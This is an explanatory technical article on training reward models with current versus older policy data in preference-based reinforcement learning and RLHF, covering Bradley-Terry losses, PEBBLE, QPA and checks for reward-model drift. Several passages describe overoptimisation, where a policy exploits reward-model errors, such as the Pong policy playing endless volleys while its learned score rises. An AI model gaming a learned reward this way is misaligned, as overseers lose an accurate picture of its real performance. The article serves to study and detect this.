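# Training reward models on data from the current policy or from older ones

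## How a reward model is trained while a policy learns

A reward model is a neural network that gives behaviour a numerical score. Developers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, such as a natural-looking walk for a robot or a useful summary of an article. People compare two examples at a time and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. A second system, the policy, learns to choose actions that raise the score. Policies are now usually neural networks too. Researchers working on simulated robots mostly call this method preference-based reinforcement learning, and those working on language models call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

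The policy's behaviour changes as it trains. A pair of clips from the first hour may show behaviour that has disappeared by the tenth, and a reward model trained on such pairs can misjudge what the policy does now. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to show labellers clips from only the current policy or from earlier versions too.

### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the current form of the procedure, in which three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in an environment (a physics simulator or an Atari game), and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the scores that the reward model predicts. The second process selects pairs of segments, which are short stretches of an episode, and shows them to a person as video clips of one to two seconds. The person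 picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the pair is excluded from the data. The third process refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the refitted model supplies the scores for the first process.

Labellers see very little of what the policy does. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons between pairs of 25-step segments and trained each policy for 50 million steps. The comparisons therefore covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the total, and the reward model had to generalise to score the rest. The timing of the labels also matters, since comparisons gathered only at the start of training gave poor policies.

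### From a comparison to a score

A label covers a whole segment, but the policy needs a score at every step. The reward model therefore gives each step a score $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$, which depends on the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the scores in a segment add up to a total $R$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two totals into the probability that a labeller prefers segment A to segment B:

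$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad R = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the scores total 2 for segment A and 1 for segment B. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted preference for A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If each segment has 50 steps, the average scores are 0.04 and 0.02 per step, so a small difference per step can produce a fairly confident prediction.

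Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the stored comparisons:

$$L = -\left[\, y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

The label $(y_A, y_B)$ is (1, 0) if the labeller chose A, (0, 1) if the labeller chose B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 for a vote for A and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 for a vote for B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $R_A - R_B$ is $P(A \succ B) - y_A$. A vote for A therefore widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so the reward model changes most when it gave the label a low probability.

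The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding a constant to every step's score changes no prediction when the segments have equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to zero mean and constant spread before training the policy on them. The reward model is trained only on steps that appear in labelled comparisons, so its scores are extrapolations when the policy visits states unlike any of those.

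### Current behaviour and old behaviour

On-policy data is behaviour that the current policy produces. Off-policy data comes from any other policy, including an earlier version of the same network. Near-policy data is off-policy data from the last few episodes, when the policy was almost the same as it is now. These terms can describe the data that trains the policy or the data that trains the reward model, and the two can differ. For example, a developer can train a policy only on its own fresh behaviour while using a reward model trained on months-old comparisons.

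Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how much old behaviour they can use. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard on-policy algorithm, collects a batch of behaviour with the current policy, learns from it, and discards it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) designed PPO to make several passes over each batch. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) therefore overstates the case against PPO when it attributes the large amount of data on-policy methods need to their collecting new samples for each gradient step. The same paper introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps past transitions (each a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly.

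SAC can do this because of the way it trains its critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from taking an action in a state. For each stored transition the critic's target is

$$r + \gamma \left[\, Q(s', a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a' \mid s') \,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi$$

Here $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the store, while the next action $a'$ comes from the current policy $\pi$. The factor $\gamma$ discounts the future, $Q$ is the critic's own estimate, and the last term is a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for acting unpredictably. An old transition records where an action led from a given state, and that remains true whichever policy chose the action. SAC can therefore use one step of experience for many updates, which is why it needs fewer environment steps.

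When the reward is itself learned, stored data poses a problem because the stored $r$ came from an older reward model. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms for this reason. Their choice also incidentally determined whose behaviour was labelled, since an on-policy learner has only fresh behaviour and every new pair therefore shows roughly the current policy. An off-policy learner has an archive that may reach back to its first random movements, and code that draws pairs evenly from that archive will show labellers a lot of behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, considered running the current policy afresh just to produce clips for labelling, but those extra runs use up the environment steps that off-policy learning was meant to save, so near-policy data serves as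 a compromise.

### PEBBLE, B-Pref and the three buffers

Most later work on simulated control starts from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which combines SAC with a learned reward. A randomly initialised policy moves mostly aimlessly, and people find its clips hard to judge, so for the first 10,000 steps PEBBLE uses no labels and rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward in this phase is the logarithm of the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer. After that, PEBBLE selects a set of pairs of clips to be labelled at fixed intervals. By default, it chooses the pairs on which the reward model's prediction is closest to an even split. It then refits the reward model on the new labels, recomputes the rewards in the buffer, and goes back to training the policy with SAC.

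With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Preference PPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Off-policy learning cannot explain the whole difference, because PEBBLE also used exploratory pre-training and a different rule for choosing pairs, and pre-training also helped Preference PPO on two of the three tasks.

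*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with two locomotion tasks, two robot-arm tasks and reference code. It compared the two algorithms more fairly by giving both the same pre-training and the same rule for choosing pairs. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks.

According to Hu and colleagues, who built their own method on the B-Pref code, that code keeps three separate stores:

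| Buffer | Contents | Used to | What its length controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Transitions with their predicted rewards | Train the policy and the critic | How old the policy's training experience can be |
| Query buffer | A copy of the experience without the rewards | Draw pairs for labelling | How old the behaviour that labellers see can be |
| Preference buffer | Pairs with their labels | Train the reward model | How long an old label keeps its influence |

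These lengths can be set independently. The query buffer drops its oldest episodes first, and Hu and colleagues list its size as 100 in their settings for PEBBLE. A developer can shorten it without changing SAC's replay buffer, so that labellers judge only recent behaviour while the policy still learns from everything. The preference buffer can have a limit too. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

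Names for these stores vary between papers, which causes confusion. *B-Pref* has only two stores in its pseudocode, because the same buffer is used to train the policy and to draw pairs. Its text calls this shared buffer an "annotation buffer" when discussing queries. Hu and colleagues call the store of labelled comparisons the "query buffer" in their pseudocode and the preference buffer in the rest of their paper.

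### Stand-ins for human labellers

Most of these experiments used a scripted teacher instead of people. A scripted teacher is a program with access to the task's true reward. It compares the total reward of the two segments and returns the label at once. This makes hundreds of runs practical and lets researchers evaluate a finished policy on the true reward, which the policy never received during training.

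Scripted teachers are less realistic than human labellers. The basic one never makes mistakes, so Lee and colleagues added flawed ones to B-Pref: one flips 10% of its labels, one chooses its answers at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip poor pairs or declare ties. PEBBLE and Preference PPO both often did badly with the first two, which give wrong answers. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except in one task where humans did better because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, training with human labels often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer scripted ones. A label count from a scripted experiment is therefore likely to be too low for a project with human labellers.

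Language models have no true reward function to generate labels from, so researchers often use a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model whose judgements they treat as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train a separate reward model on those labels. They then check whether the trained policy has improved by the gold model's score or only by the learned model's. This measures how well the method recovers the gold model's preferences, including its errors.

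### Three budgets

Claims of "efficiency" in this literature can refer to any of three costs.

Label efficiency is how good a policy becomes for a given number of comparisons, and results at one label budget are a poor guide to results at another. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward at making a two-legged figure walk. When Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on the same task with 100 comparisons, it scored 389, while SAC scored 949.

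Environment steps are a separate resource, and sample efficiency is how good a policy becomes for a given number of them. Steps are quick in a simulator and slow on a physical robot, which has to move for each one. Haarnoja and colleagues report that even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps.

Researchers report compute least consistently. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of compute, while the five hours of labelling behind 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, since compute already cost about as much as labelling. That held in 2017 for small networks and non-expert labellers. With specialist labellers, or a reward model as large as a language model, either labelling or compute could be the larger expense.

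Methods that need fewer environment steps or labels often use more compute. SAC needs fewer environment steps because it makes more updates from each one, and those updates take compute. Christiano and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels they needed by generating ten times as many candidate pairs as they would use, scoring them all with three reward models and sending out the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This also took more compute, and on some tasks it produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. A learning curve plotted against environment steps doesn't show compute, so a method can look twice as efficient on such a plot and still take longer to run.

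### The same loop for language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model itself is the policy. The reward model usually gives one score $r(x, y)$ to the whole response $y$, given the prompt $x$, so there is no sum over steps and the Bradley-Terry formula applies directly to the scores of two responses. Scores of 2 and 1 again predict a 73% preference. The formula is still in everyday use. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the documentation for a training library, lists Bradley-Terry reward models as the only kind the library supports. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model's role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train the reward model on preferences.

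Training a language model differs somewhat from the control experiments. In those experiments, the two segments being compared generally start from different states, whereas a labeller comparing a language model's responses normally sees two answers to the same prompt. If the prompts come from a fixed collection and each conversation ends after one response, training changes the responses but not the prompts. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, so training changes the prompts too. Steps and compute also share one budget, because taking a step means generating text, which uses compute, while labels remain a separate expense.

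RLHF for language models mostly does without replay buffers. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which made RLHF popular for language models, learn from recently generated responses. The reward model's own data can still be old. Developers commonly collect comparisons in rounds, fit a reward model, and hold it fixed while the policy trains against it. The reward model scoring the policy's new responses may therefore have been trained only on comparisons collected before the run began.

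## Why a reward model misjudges a policy it was not trained on, and how to detect it

A reward model trained on comparisons from older policies can misjudge the current policy for two reasons. The first is missing data, which leaves the reward model extrapolating to new behaviour. Labelling some of that behaviour would correct the scores. The second is misspecification, which means the model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere. Its training data determines which behaviour it fits badly, so labelling more of the old behaviour can't correct its scores for the new behaviour.

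### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose an action is a single number $a$ and the true reward is $4a - a^2$. The reward rises from 0 at $a = 0$ to a peak of 4 at $a = 2$, and falls back to 0 at $a = 4$. The reward model is a straight line, so it can't bend. To keep the arithmetic simple, it learns by least squares from scored actions instead of from comparisons. If those actions spread evenly around a centre $m$, the best slope is

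$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\; 4a - a^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = 4 - 2m$$

because symmetry makes $\mathrm{Cov}(a, a^2)$ equal to $2m\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$.

An old policy takes actions between 0 and 1, so $m = 0.5$ and the slope is +3. The line fits these actions well, with an average error of about 0.06, and it ranks every pair correctly because the true reward rises over the whole range. Training then pushes the policy towards higher scores until its actions lie between 2.5 and 3.5. Here $m = 3$ and the best slope is −2, but the old line still has a slope of +3, so it ranks 3.5 above 2.5 even though the true reward is 1.75 at 3.5 and 3.75 at 2.5.

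The table follows a policy that keeps climbing the old line, with actions that always cover a range of width 1.

| Centre of the policy's actions | Old model's average score | True average reward | Pairs the old model ranks correctly | Slope of a fresh fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 100% | +3 |
| 1.5 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 100% | +1 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 3.92 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 2.92 | 0% | −2 |
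| 3.5 | 10.67 | 1.67 | 0% | −3 |

By the last row the policy has lost everything it gained, while its learned score has risen more than sixfold.

A million extra labels for actions between 0 and 1 would leave the slope at +3. Adding an equal amount of new data from around 3 to the old data from around 0.5 lowers the slope only to +0.5, which still has the wrong sign at 3. A fit to the current policy's actions alone has a slope of $4 - 2m$, which equals the slope of the true reward at $m$. A policy that moved in small steps, with a fresh fit after each, would settle at 2, the true optimum. A crude reward model can therefore guide a policy well if developers keep refitting it to the policy's current actions.

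Giving the reward model an $a^2$ term removes the misspecification and leaves only the problem of missing data. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 scores at values of $a$ between 0 and 1, the estimate of the curve's true coefficient of −1 has a standard error of 1.3, so the fitted curve may well bend upwards. With 10,000 such scores, the standard error falls to 0.13. More old data therefore solves the problem, but slowly. Adding just 100 scores from around $a = 3$ to the original 100 reduces the standard error to 0.10.

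### Why unlimited old labels may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general argument about misspecification for language models. Let $\pi^1$ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and $\pi^i$ the current one. Let $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. Each policy has its own best parameters:

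$$\theta^\circ = \arg\min_\theta L^{\pi^1}(\theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L^{\pi^i}(\theta)$$

As old comparisons accumulate, the trained reward model comes to do as well on old pairs as $\theta^\circ$ does. But the current policy needs accurate scores on its own responses, and there $\theta^*$ is by definition at least as good:

$$L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

In the straight-line example, $\theta^\circ$ is the slope of +3 and $\theta^*$ is the slope of −2. An estimator is inconsistent if it does not approach the right value as it receives more data, and a reward model trained on $\pi^1$ is generally an inconsistent estimator of $\theta^*$. The policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, depends on the reward model's scores, so it is generally inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not find the best policy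 even with unlimited comparisons and training.

This assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, and if the old policy gave every possible response some probability, as language models do, the true reward would minimise both losses and the two sides would be equal. However, a response with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear in 100,000 comparisons, so even a perfectly flexible reward model would have too little data about it. Real projects probably suffer from both this shortage of data and the reward model's limited flexibility.

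Ackermann and colleagues also bound the excess loss by the sum of two terms: how much worse the old model does on new pairs than on old ones, and how much better $\theta^*$ does on new pairs than on old ones. Only the sum has to be non-negative. Either term can be negative if one policy's pairs are easier to judge, so the paper is wrong to claim that both are positive by definition when the policies differ. An upper bound above zero also doesn't prove that the excess loss is above zero. The inequality between the two minimisers doesn't rely on this step.

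They demonstrated the effect on a small problem with two-dimensional actions, a bumpy reward function and a reward model with four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on pairs from the initial policy, but its accuracy on the current policy's pairs fell quickly during training, and the true reward rose and then declined. Such a small network can hardly fit a bumpy function, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how much it matters for large models. In their summarisation experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and the smallest learned reward model had about 1 billion, so some misspecification is plausible there too. Their remedy, importance weighting, gives more weight to the old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce.

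### How errors add up over an episode

In control tasks, a small error in the score at each step can become a large error in the policy's estimated long-run reward. Hu and colleagues give a bound for this. Let $d^\pi$ be the policy's visitation distribution, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap between learned and true reward over $d^\pi$, and let $\alpha$ be the critic's average error in estimating the long-run value of the learned reward. The average error in value is then at most

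$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma} + \alpha$$

The experiments used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so the bound multiplies the reward error $\varepsilon$ by 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.01 / (1 - 0.99) + \alpha = 1 + \alpha$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so an error of 1 is fairly small.

Only the reward model's errors in places the current policy visits count towards $\varepsilon$, so the model could be badly wrong everywhere else without affecting the bound. Hu and colleagues use this to explain why labels should go to the current policy's behaviour, though they describe the bound as an intuition rather than a tight result.

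The proof has a gap. It splits a value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next step, then averages the next step over $d^\pi$ again, which is valid only if $d^\pi$ is stationary, meaning that one more step leaves the distribution unchanged. The usual discounted visitation distribution, which weights step $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$, is generally not stationary. Suppose a policy never visits the same state twice in an episode and the whole reward error falls on step 200. The error affects the values of all 201 states from step 0 to step 200, and the average error in value is $201\varepsilon$, twice the bound. The bound holds if every step of a fixed-length episode counts equally and rewards stop when the episode ends, because each step's error then reaches earlier steps with weights of 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, which never add up to more than $1/(1-\gamma)$.

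More seriously, the bound covers only the evaluation of the current policy and doesn't limit the error once training changes that policy. In the straight-line example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.06 while the actions lie between 0 and 1. Training the policy on that same line moves its actions to around 3.5, where the error is 8.9.

### Accurate on its training data, bad for the policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies this danger mathematically. Ackermann and colleagues summarise its result as showing that, under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret. Regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one. In the example, a policy that ends up taking action 3.5 has a regret of 4 − 1.75 = 2.25, although the reward model fitted its training data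 almost perfectly. The result doesn't establish how often this happens.

The reward model misjudged later policies when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting policies were poor. In the Atari games, these runs used 5,000 comparisons, while the standard runs used 5,500, of which only 500 came from the untrained policy. A scripted teacher supplied the labels in both cases, so labelling mistakes can't explain the difference.

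In Pong, the start-only policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving into situations the early comparisons didn't cover, so that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player probably misses the ball often and seldom wins a point, so a reward model trained on its clips would learn much more about losing than about winning.

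Missing data is the more likely cause in Pong. The same reward-model design matched or came close to reinforcement learning on the true reward when comparisons were collected throughout training, even with 3,300 labels, so the network could evidently represent Pong's reward well enough to train a good player. The experiment can't rule out misspecification, though, because the standard runs kept refitting the reward model as the policy changed.

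### Checking whether the labels still resemble the policy

The cheapest check needs no new labels. A developer takes the labelled segments and calculates the log-likelihood of their actions under the current policy, i.e. the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose those actions. If this value is much lower than for segments the policy has just produced, the labels describe behaviour that the policy now rarely produces.

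Hu and colleagues ran this check on three locomotion tasks each time the algorithm chose segments for labelling. The segments that PEBBLE chose had a low likelihood under the current policy, and choosing from recent episodes raised that likelihood substantially. In an earlier, simpler test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, and the whole run used only eight comparisons. Random selection from the archive and selection by disagreement between reward models both typically picked segments outside the area the policy was visiting at the time.

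This check can miss a change in which states the policy visits, because a policy gives probabilities to actions, not states. If the policy no longer reaches part of the environment but would still act the same way there, labelled segments from that part can still have a high likelihood. The check also misses new behaviour that has no labels. Developers who keep a copy of the old policy can look for such behaviour by calculating the likelihood of new segments under the old policy.

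A low likelihood also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because some reward models generalise well to unfamiliar behaviour. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a large language model judge of mathematical answers on 1,024 answers from four other models. They then trained a different, smaller model for 100 steps with the judge's scores as the reward. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and the gap didn't grow as the policy changed. The study is a preprint from the company that built the judge. It used one training run per reward and covered problems with checkable answers.

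### Ranking accuracy on fresh pairs

A more direct check is to draw pairs of responses from the current policy, have them labelled, and count how often the reward model ranks them correctly. These pairs have to stay out of the training data. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so small changes between checks could be sampling noise.

Accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for accuracy on the policy's own training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared both measures with how much language models improved when trained on each reward model. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the improvement much better than accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2, which correlated negatively with improvement. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also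 warns that accuracy may not match a reward model's usefulness in practice, and reports that many reward models do worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

Accuracy on fresh pairs can fall even when the reward model hasn't got worse. As a policy improves, its responses may become more alike and harder to tell apart, for people as well as for the reward model. To check for this, a second person can label some of the pairs. If the labellers agree less often than before, some of the fall in accuracy comes from harder pairs.

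Overall accuracy can also overstate how well a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison many training methods rely on. Over the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in training, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. But those pairs mix easy problems with hard ones. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge gave it the top score 59.3% of the time. That is much better than the 12.5% expected by chance, but well below what the overall figure suggests.

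The check covers only behaviour that the policy has already reached. In the table, the old line ranks every pair correctly until the policy nears the peak, and then its accuracy falls sharply as the policy moves a little further. A good result therefore soon goes out of date, and developers need to repeat the check as the policy changes.

### Comparing learned scores with an independent judgement

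Developers can also score a sample of the policy's current behaviour with both the reward model and an independent judge, either a person or a separate model. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the judge's stall or fall, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The comparison can catch errors that ranking misses. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on problems that their starting model mostly failed, the judge still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time, but its average score was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. They attribute the gap to calibration on answers of mixed difficulty. The shift therefore came more from the choice of problems than from changes in the policy, so labelling recent responses wouldn't prevent it unless the prompts changed as well.

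This judge's scores are probabilities, so a developer can compare them directly with a success rate. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer using those has to compare trends over time while keeping the reward model and its scaling fixed.

Averages can hide errors that cancel out, such as wrong answers scored too high and right ones scored too low. A gap can also appear well before the reward model does any harm. When the policy in the table is centred on 1.5, its learned score is already one point too high, but the old line still slopes in the right direction. The second judge also has to be independent of the reward model, because a judge that learned from the same old comparisons may share its mistakes.

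### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same job, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If the models give a new segment widely different scores, this suggests that the labels didn't contain enough information to determine its score. Developers can run this check on all of the policy's behaviour without any new labels, but they have to train and run several reward models.

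Disagreement between models reveals missing data well. In the example with the $a^2$ term, models trained on separate sets of 100 old scores would fit noticeably different curves and disagree strongly about actions around 3. But disagreement can completely fail to reveal misspecification. Straight lines trained on separate sets of 10,000 old scores would all have slopes within about 0.1 of +3, and would agree almost perfectly that 3.5 is better than 2.5.

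Christiano and colleagues called disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble a "crude approximation" of uncertainty. Ackermann and colleagues note that several studies got a better final policy by training on an ensemble, but that ensembles don't address distribution shift directly. High disagreement is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but the scores may still be wrong when the models agree, so agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

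### Telling the two causes apart

If fresh labels reveal a problem, the developer can look for its cause by training a new copy of the reward model on the old and fresh comparisons together and testing it on held-out pairs of both kinds. If the problem was missing data, accuracy on fresh pairs should rise while accuracy on old pairs stays about the same. If it was misspecification, the new copy will do badly on one kind or the other, and giving more weight to the fresh comparisons will raise accuracy on fresh pairs but lower it on old ones. A larger reward model that does well on both would confirm that the original was too simple.

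The result affects whether to keep old comparisons. If the problem was missing data, they can stay in the training set because they don't conflict with the new ones. If the model is too simple, they pull it away from the best fit to current behaviour, which gives the developer a reason to drop them or reduce their weight. In both cases, the developer needs labels for current behaviour. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that this holds even for strong language models used as judges. Judges trained on-policy gave better results than both judges trained off-policy and a larger model that was only prompted to judge.

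## How to label recent episodes and train on the result

Hu and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) designed query-policy alignment (QPA), a training procedure that keeps new labels close to the current policy. A query is a pair of segments shown to a labeller. QPA modifies PEBBLE in two main ways. Labellers see pairs from only the last few episodes, and those episodes also supply half of the critic's training data.

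### The procedure

The developer chooses how many episodes the query buffer holds (N), how many steps pass between labelling sessions, and how many pairs each session labels. After an optional period of exploration without labels, the program repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and store its experience in both the replay buffer and the query buffer. When the query buffer has more than N episodes, delete the oldest.
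2. At each labelling session, draw random pairs of segments from the query buffer and have a person or a scripted teacher label them.
3. Add the new comparisons to the preference buffer, which still holds those from every earlier session.
4. Train the reward model on the preference buffer, using several shortened copies of each comparison.
5. Recompute the reward of every transition in the replay buffer with the new reward model.
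6. Until the next session, train the critic and the policy with SAC on batches that come half from the whole replay buffer and half from the last N episodes.

The method takes about 20 lines of changes to the B-Pref code. It needs just one reward model because it picks recent pairs at random. In the same experiments, PEBBLE trained three reward models and chose the pairs on which they disagreed most.

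Human labellers need videos, which a program generally can't draw from the numbers the policy observes. Hu and colleagues therefore pass the simulator's physical state at each step to the labelling function, which replays both segments and saves them as clips. The labeller types 0 or 1 to choose a segment, or any other number to skip the pair. The function printed in their paper joins two array conditions with Python's `and`, which raises an error whenever a session has more than one pair. Putting each condition in parentheses and joining them with `&` fixes the error.

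### Eight comparisons on a plane

Hu and colleagues introduce the problem with a task simple enough to plot. A point starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move by up to 1 in each coordinate per step, so the shortest route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and a scripted teacher compares five-step segments by their total reward. The teacher therefore prefers whichever segment is closer to the goal on average. It labels one pair in each of eight sessions, so the reward model learns from at most 80 steps of behaviour.

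They ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing pairs: at random from the archive, by disagreement between reward models, and from recently collected segments. They chose the first pair at random in all three runs. In the plots of the third to fifth pairs, only choosing from recent segments reliably gave segments from the policy's current route. The policy trained this way also did much better than the other two, with eight labels in each run.

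Suppose the policy can already reach (6, 6) but then drifts sideways. A label that prefers a segment around (3, 3) to one around (1, 4) is correct, but it gives only indirect guidance about where to go from (6, 6). Comparing a recent segment that heads for (8, 8) with one that heads for (8, 4) addresses the drift directly.

The learned reward was useful even though it didn't match the true one. Hu and colleagues report that the reward learned from recent segments discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did. Their description of the task is inconsistent, giving the plane as 10 by 10 in the main text and 20 by 20 in the appendix. The size matters because an untrained policy has more room on a larger plane to wander away from the goal and fill the archive with irrelevant segments. The example shows how a label can be wasted, but it doesn't show how often this happens in harder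 tasks.

### The cost of fresh episodes

Running the current policy just to produce clips for labelling can add many steps to training. In the settings that Hu and colleagues list for Walker-walk, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, a labelling session takes place every 20,000 steps. Running ten fresh episodes of 1,000 steps before each session would add 10,000 steps, or 50%. QPA adds none because it draws its pairs from episodes that the policy has already completed during training.

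Developers could save environment steps by collecting fewer fresh episodes. Ten pairs of 50-step segments contain 1,000 steps of behaviour, as many as a single episode, but pairs cut from one episode may look much alike. Developers could also put the fresh episodes in the replay buffer so that SAC can learn from them too, although the policy would not be updated while it collected them. Hu and colleagues didn't test this option, and it may be worth trying in a fast simulator. On a physical robot, the near-policy version is the safer choice.

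The near-policy version relies on the policy changing little over N episodes. With one SAC update per environment step, the policy receives about 10,000 updates in ten episodes. A quickly learning policy could change a lot in that time, while one that has almost stopped improving may behave much as it did 100 episodes ago.

### What ten episodes cover

Hu and colleagues set N to 10 for all six locomotion tasks. In Walker-walk, the policy completes 20 episodes between labelling sessions, so the query buffer holds the more recent half of those episodes. Each session covers ten pairs, so ten sessions use up the budget of 100 comparisons.

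Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) list a query buffer of 100 for PEBBLE. The 100 almost certainly counts episodes, because N does and QPA only shortens the same buffer. They also adapted most of their released code from B-Pref, so a change of units is unlikely. If the 100 does count episodes, PEBBLE's buffer reached back 100,000 steps, or five intervals, and the baseline was already limited to fairly recent data. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, describe B-Pref as drawing pairs from a buffer of all past experience. The experiments would then compare the last 10 episodes with the last 100, and they may understate how much recent episodes help compared with an unlimited archive.

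The two buffers also differ less at the start of a run. If the first session comes straight after pre-training, at about step 10,000, both buffers hold the same ten or so episodes. For the next four sessions, up to step 90,000, the longer buffer contains every episode, including the unrewarded exploration. It starts dropping old episodes only after step 100,000, when half of the labels have been used. The baseline therefore used many of its labels while its archive was short but still included some of its least useful behaviour.

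The same N has different effects in different tasks, because the sessions vary in frequency and size:

| Task | Steps between sessions | Pairs per session | Reach of 10 episodes | Reach of 100 episodes | Total length of labelled segments, relative to 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, Walker-run, Cheetah-run | 20,000 | 10 | 0.5 intervals | 5 intervals | 10% |
| Quadruped-walk, Quadruped-run | 30,000 | 100 | 0.33 intervals | 3.3 intervals | 100% |
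| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 50 | 2 intervals | 20 intervals | 50% |

In the Quadruped tasks, a session uses 200 segments of 50 steps, as many steps in total as the query buffer holds. If the segments start at random points, about 37% of the steps in the buffer appear in no segment and many others appear in several, so labellers judge some moments repeatedly. A developer who increases the number of pairs per session should therefore consider increasing N too.

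Hu and colleagues used larger buffers for the three robot-arm tasks, with 30 episodes for opening a drawer and for unlocking a door, and 60 for opening a door. Ten episodes is a sensible starting point for locomotion, but their settings don't support it as a general rule.

Labels continue to age after a session. In Walker-walk, the segments are at most 10,000 steps old when the teacher labels them. The policy then trains for another 20,000 steps before the next session, so the behaviour behind the newest labels is 20,000 to 30,000 steps old by then. Halving N to 5 would reduce the maximum to 25,000 steps. Labelling five pairs every 10,000 steps would reduce it to 20,000 with the same number of labels and the same N. If labellers are available that often, more frequent sessions can reduce the age of the labels more than a shorter buffer can.

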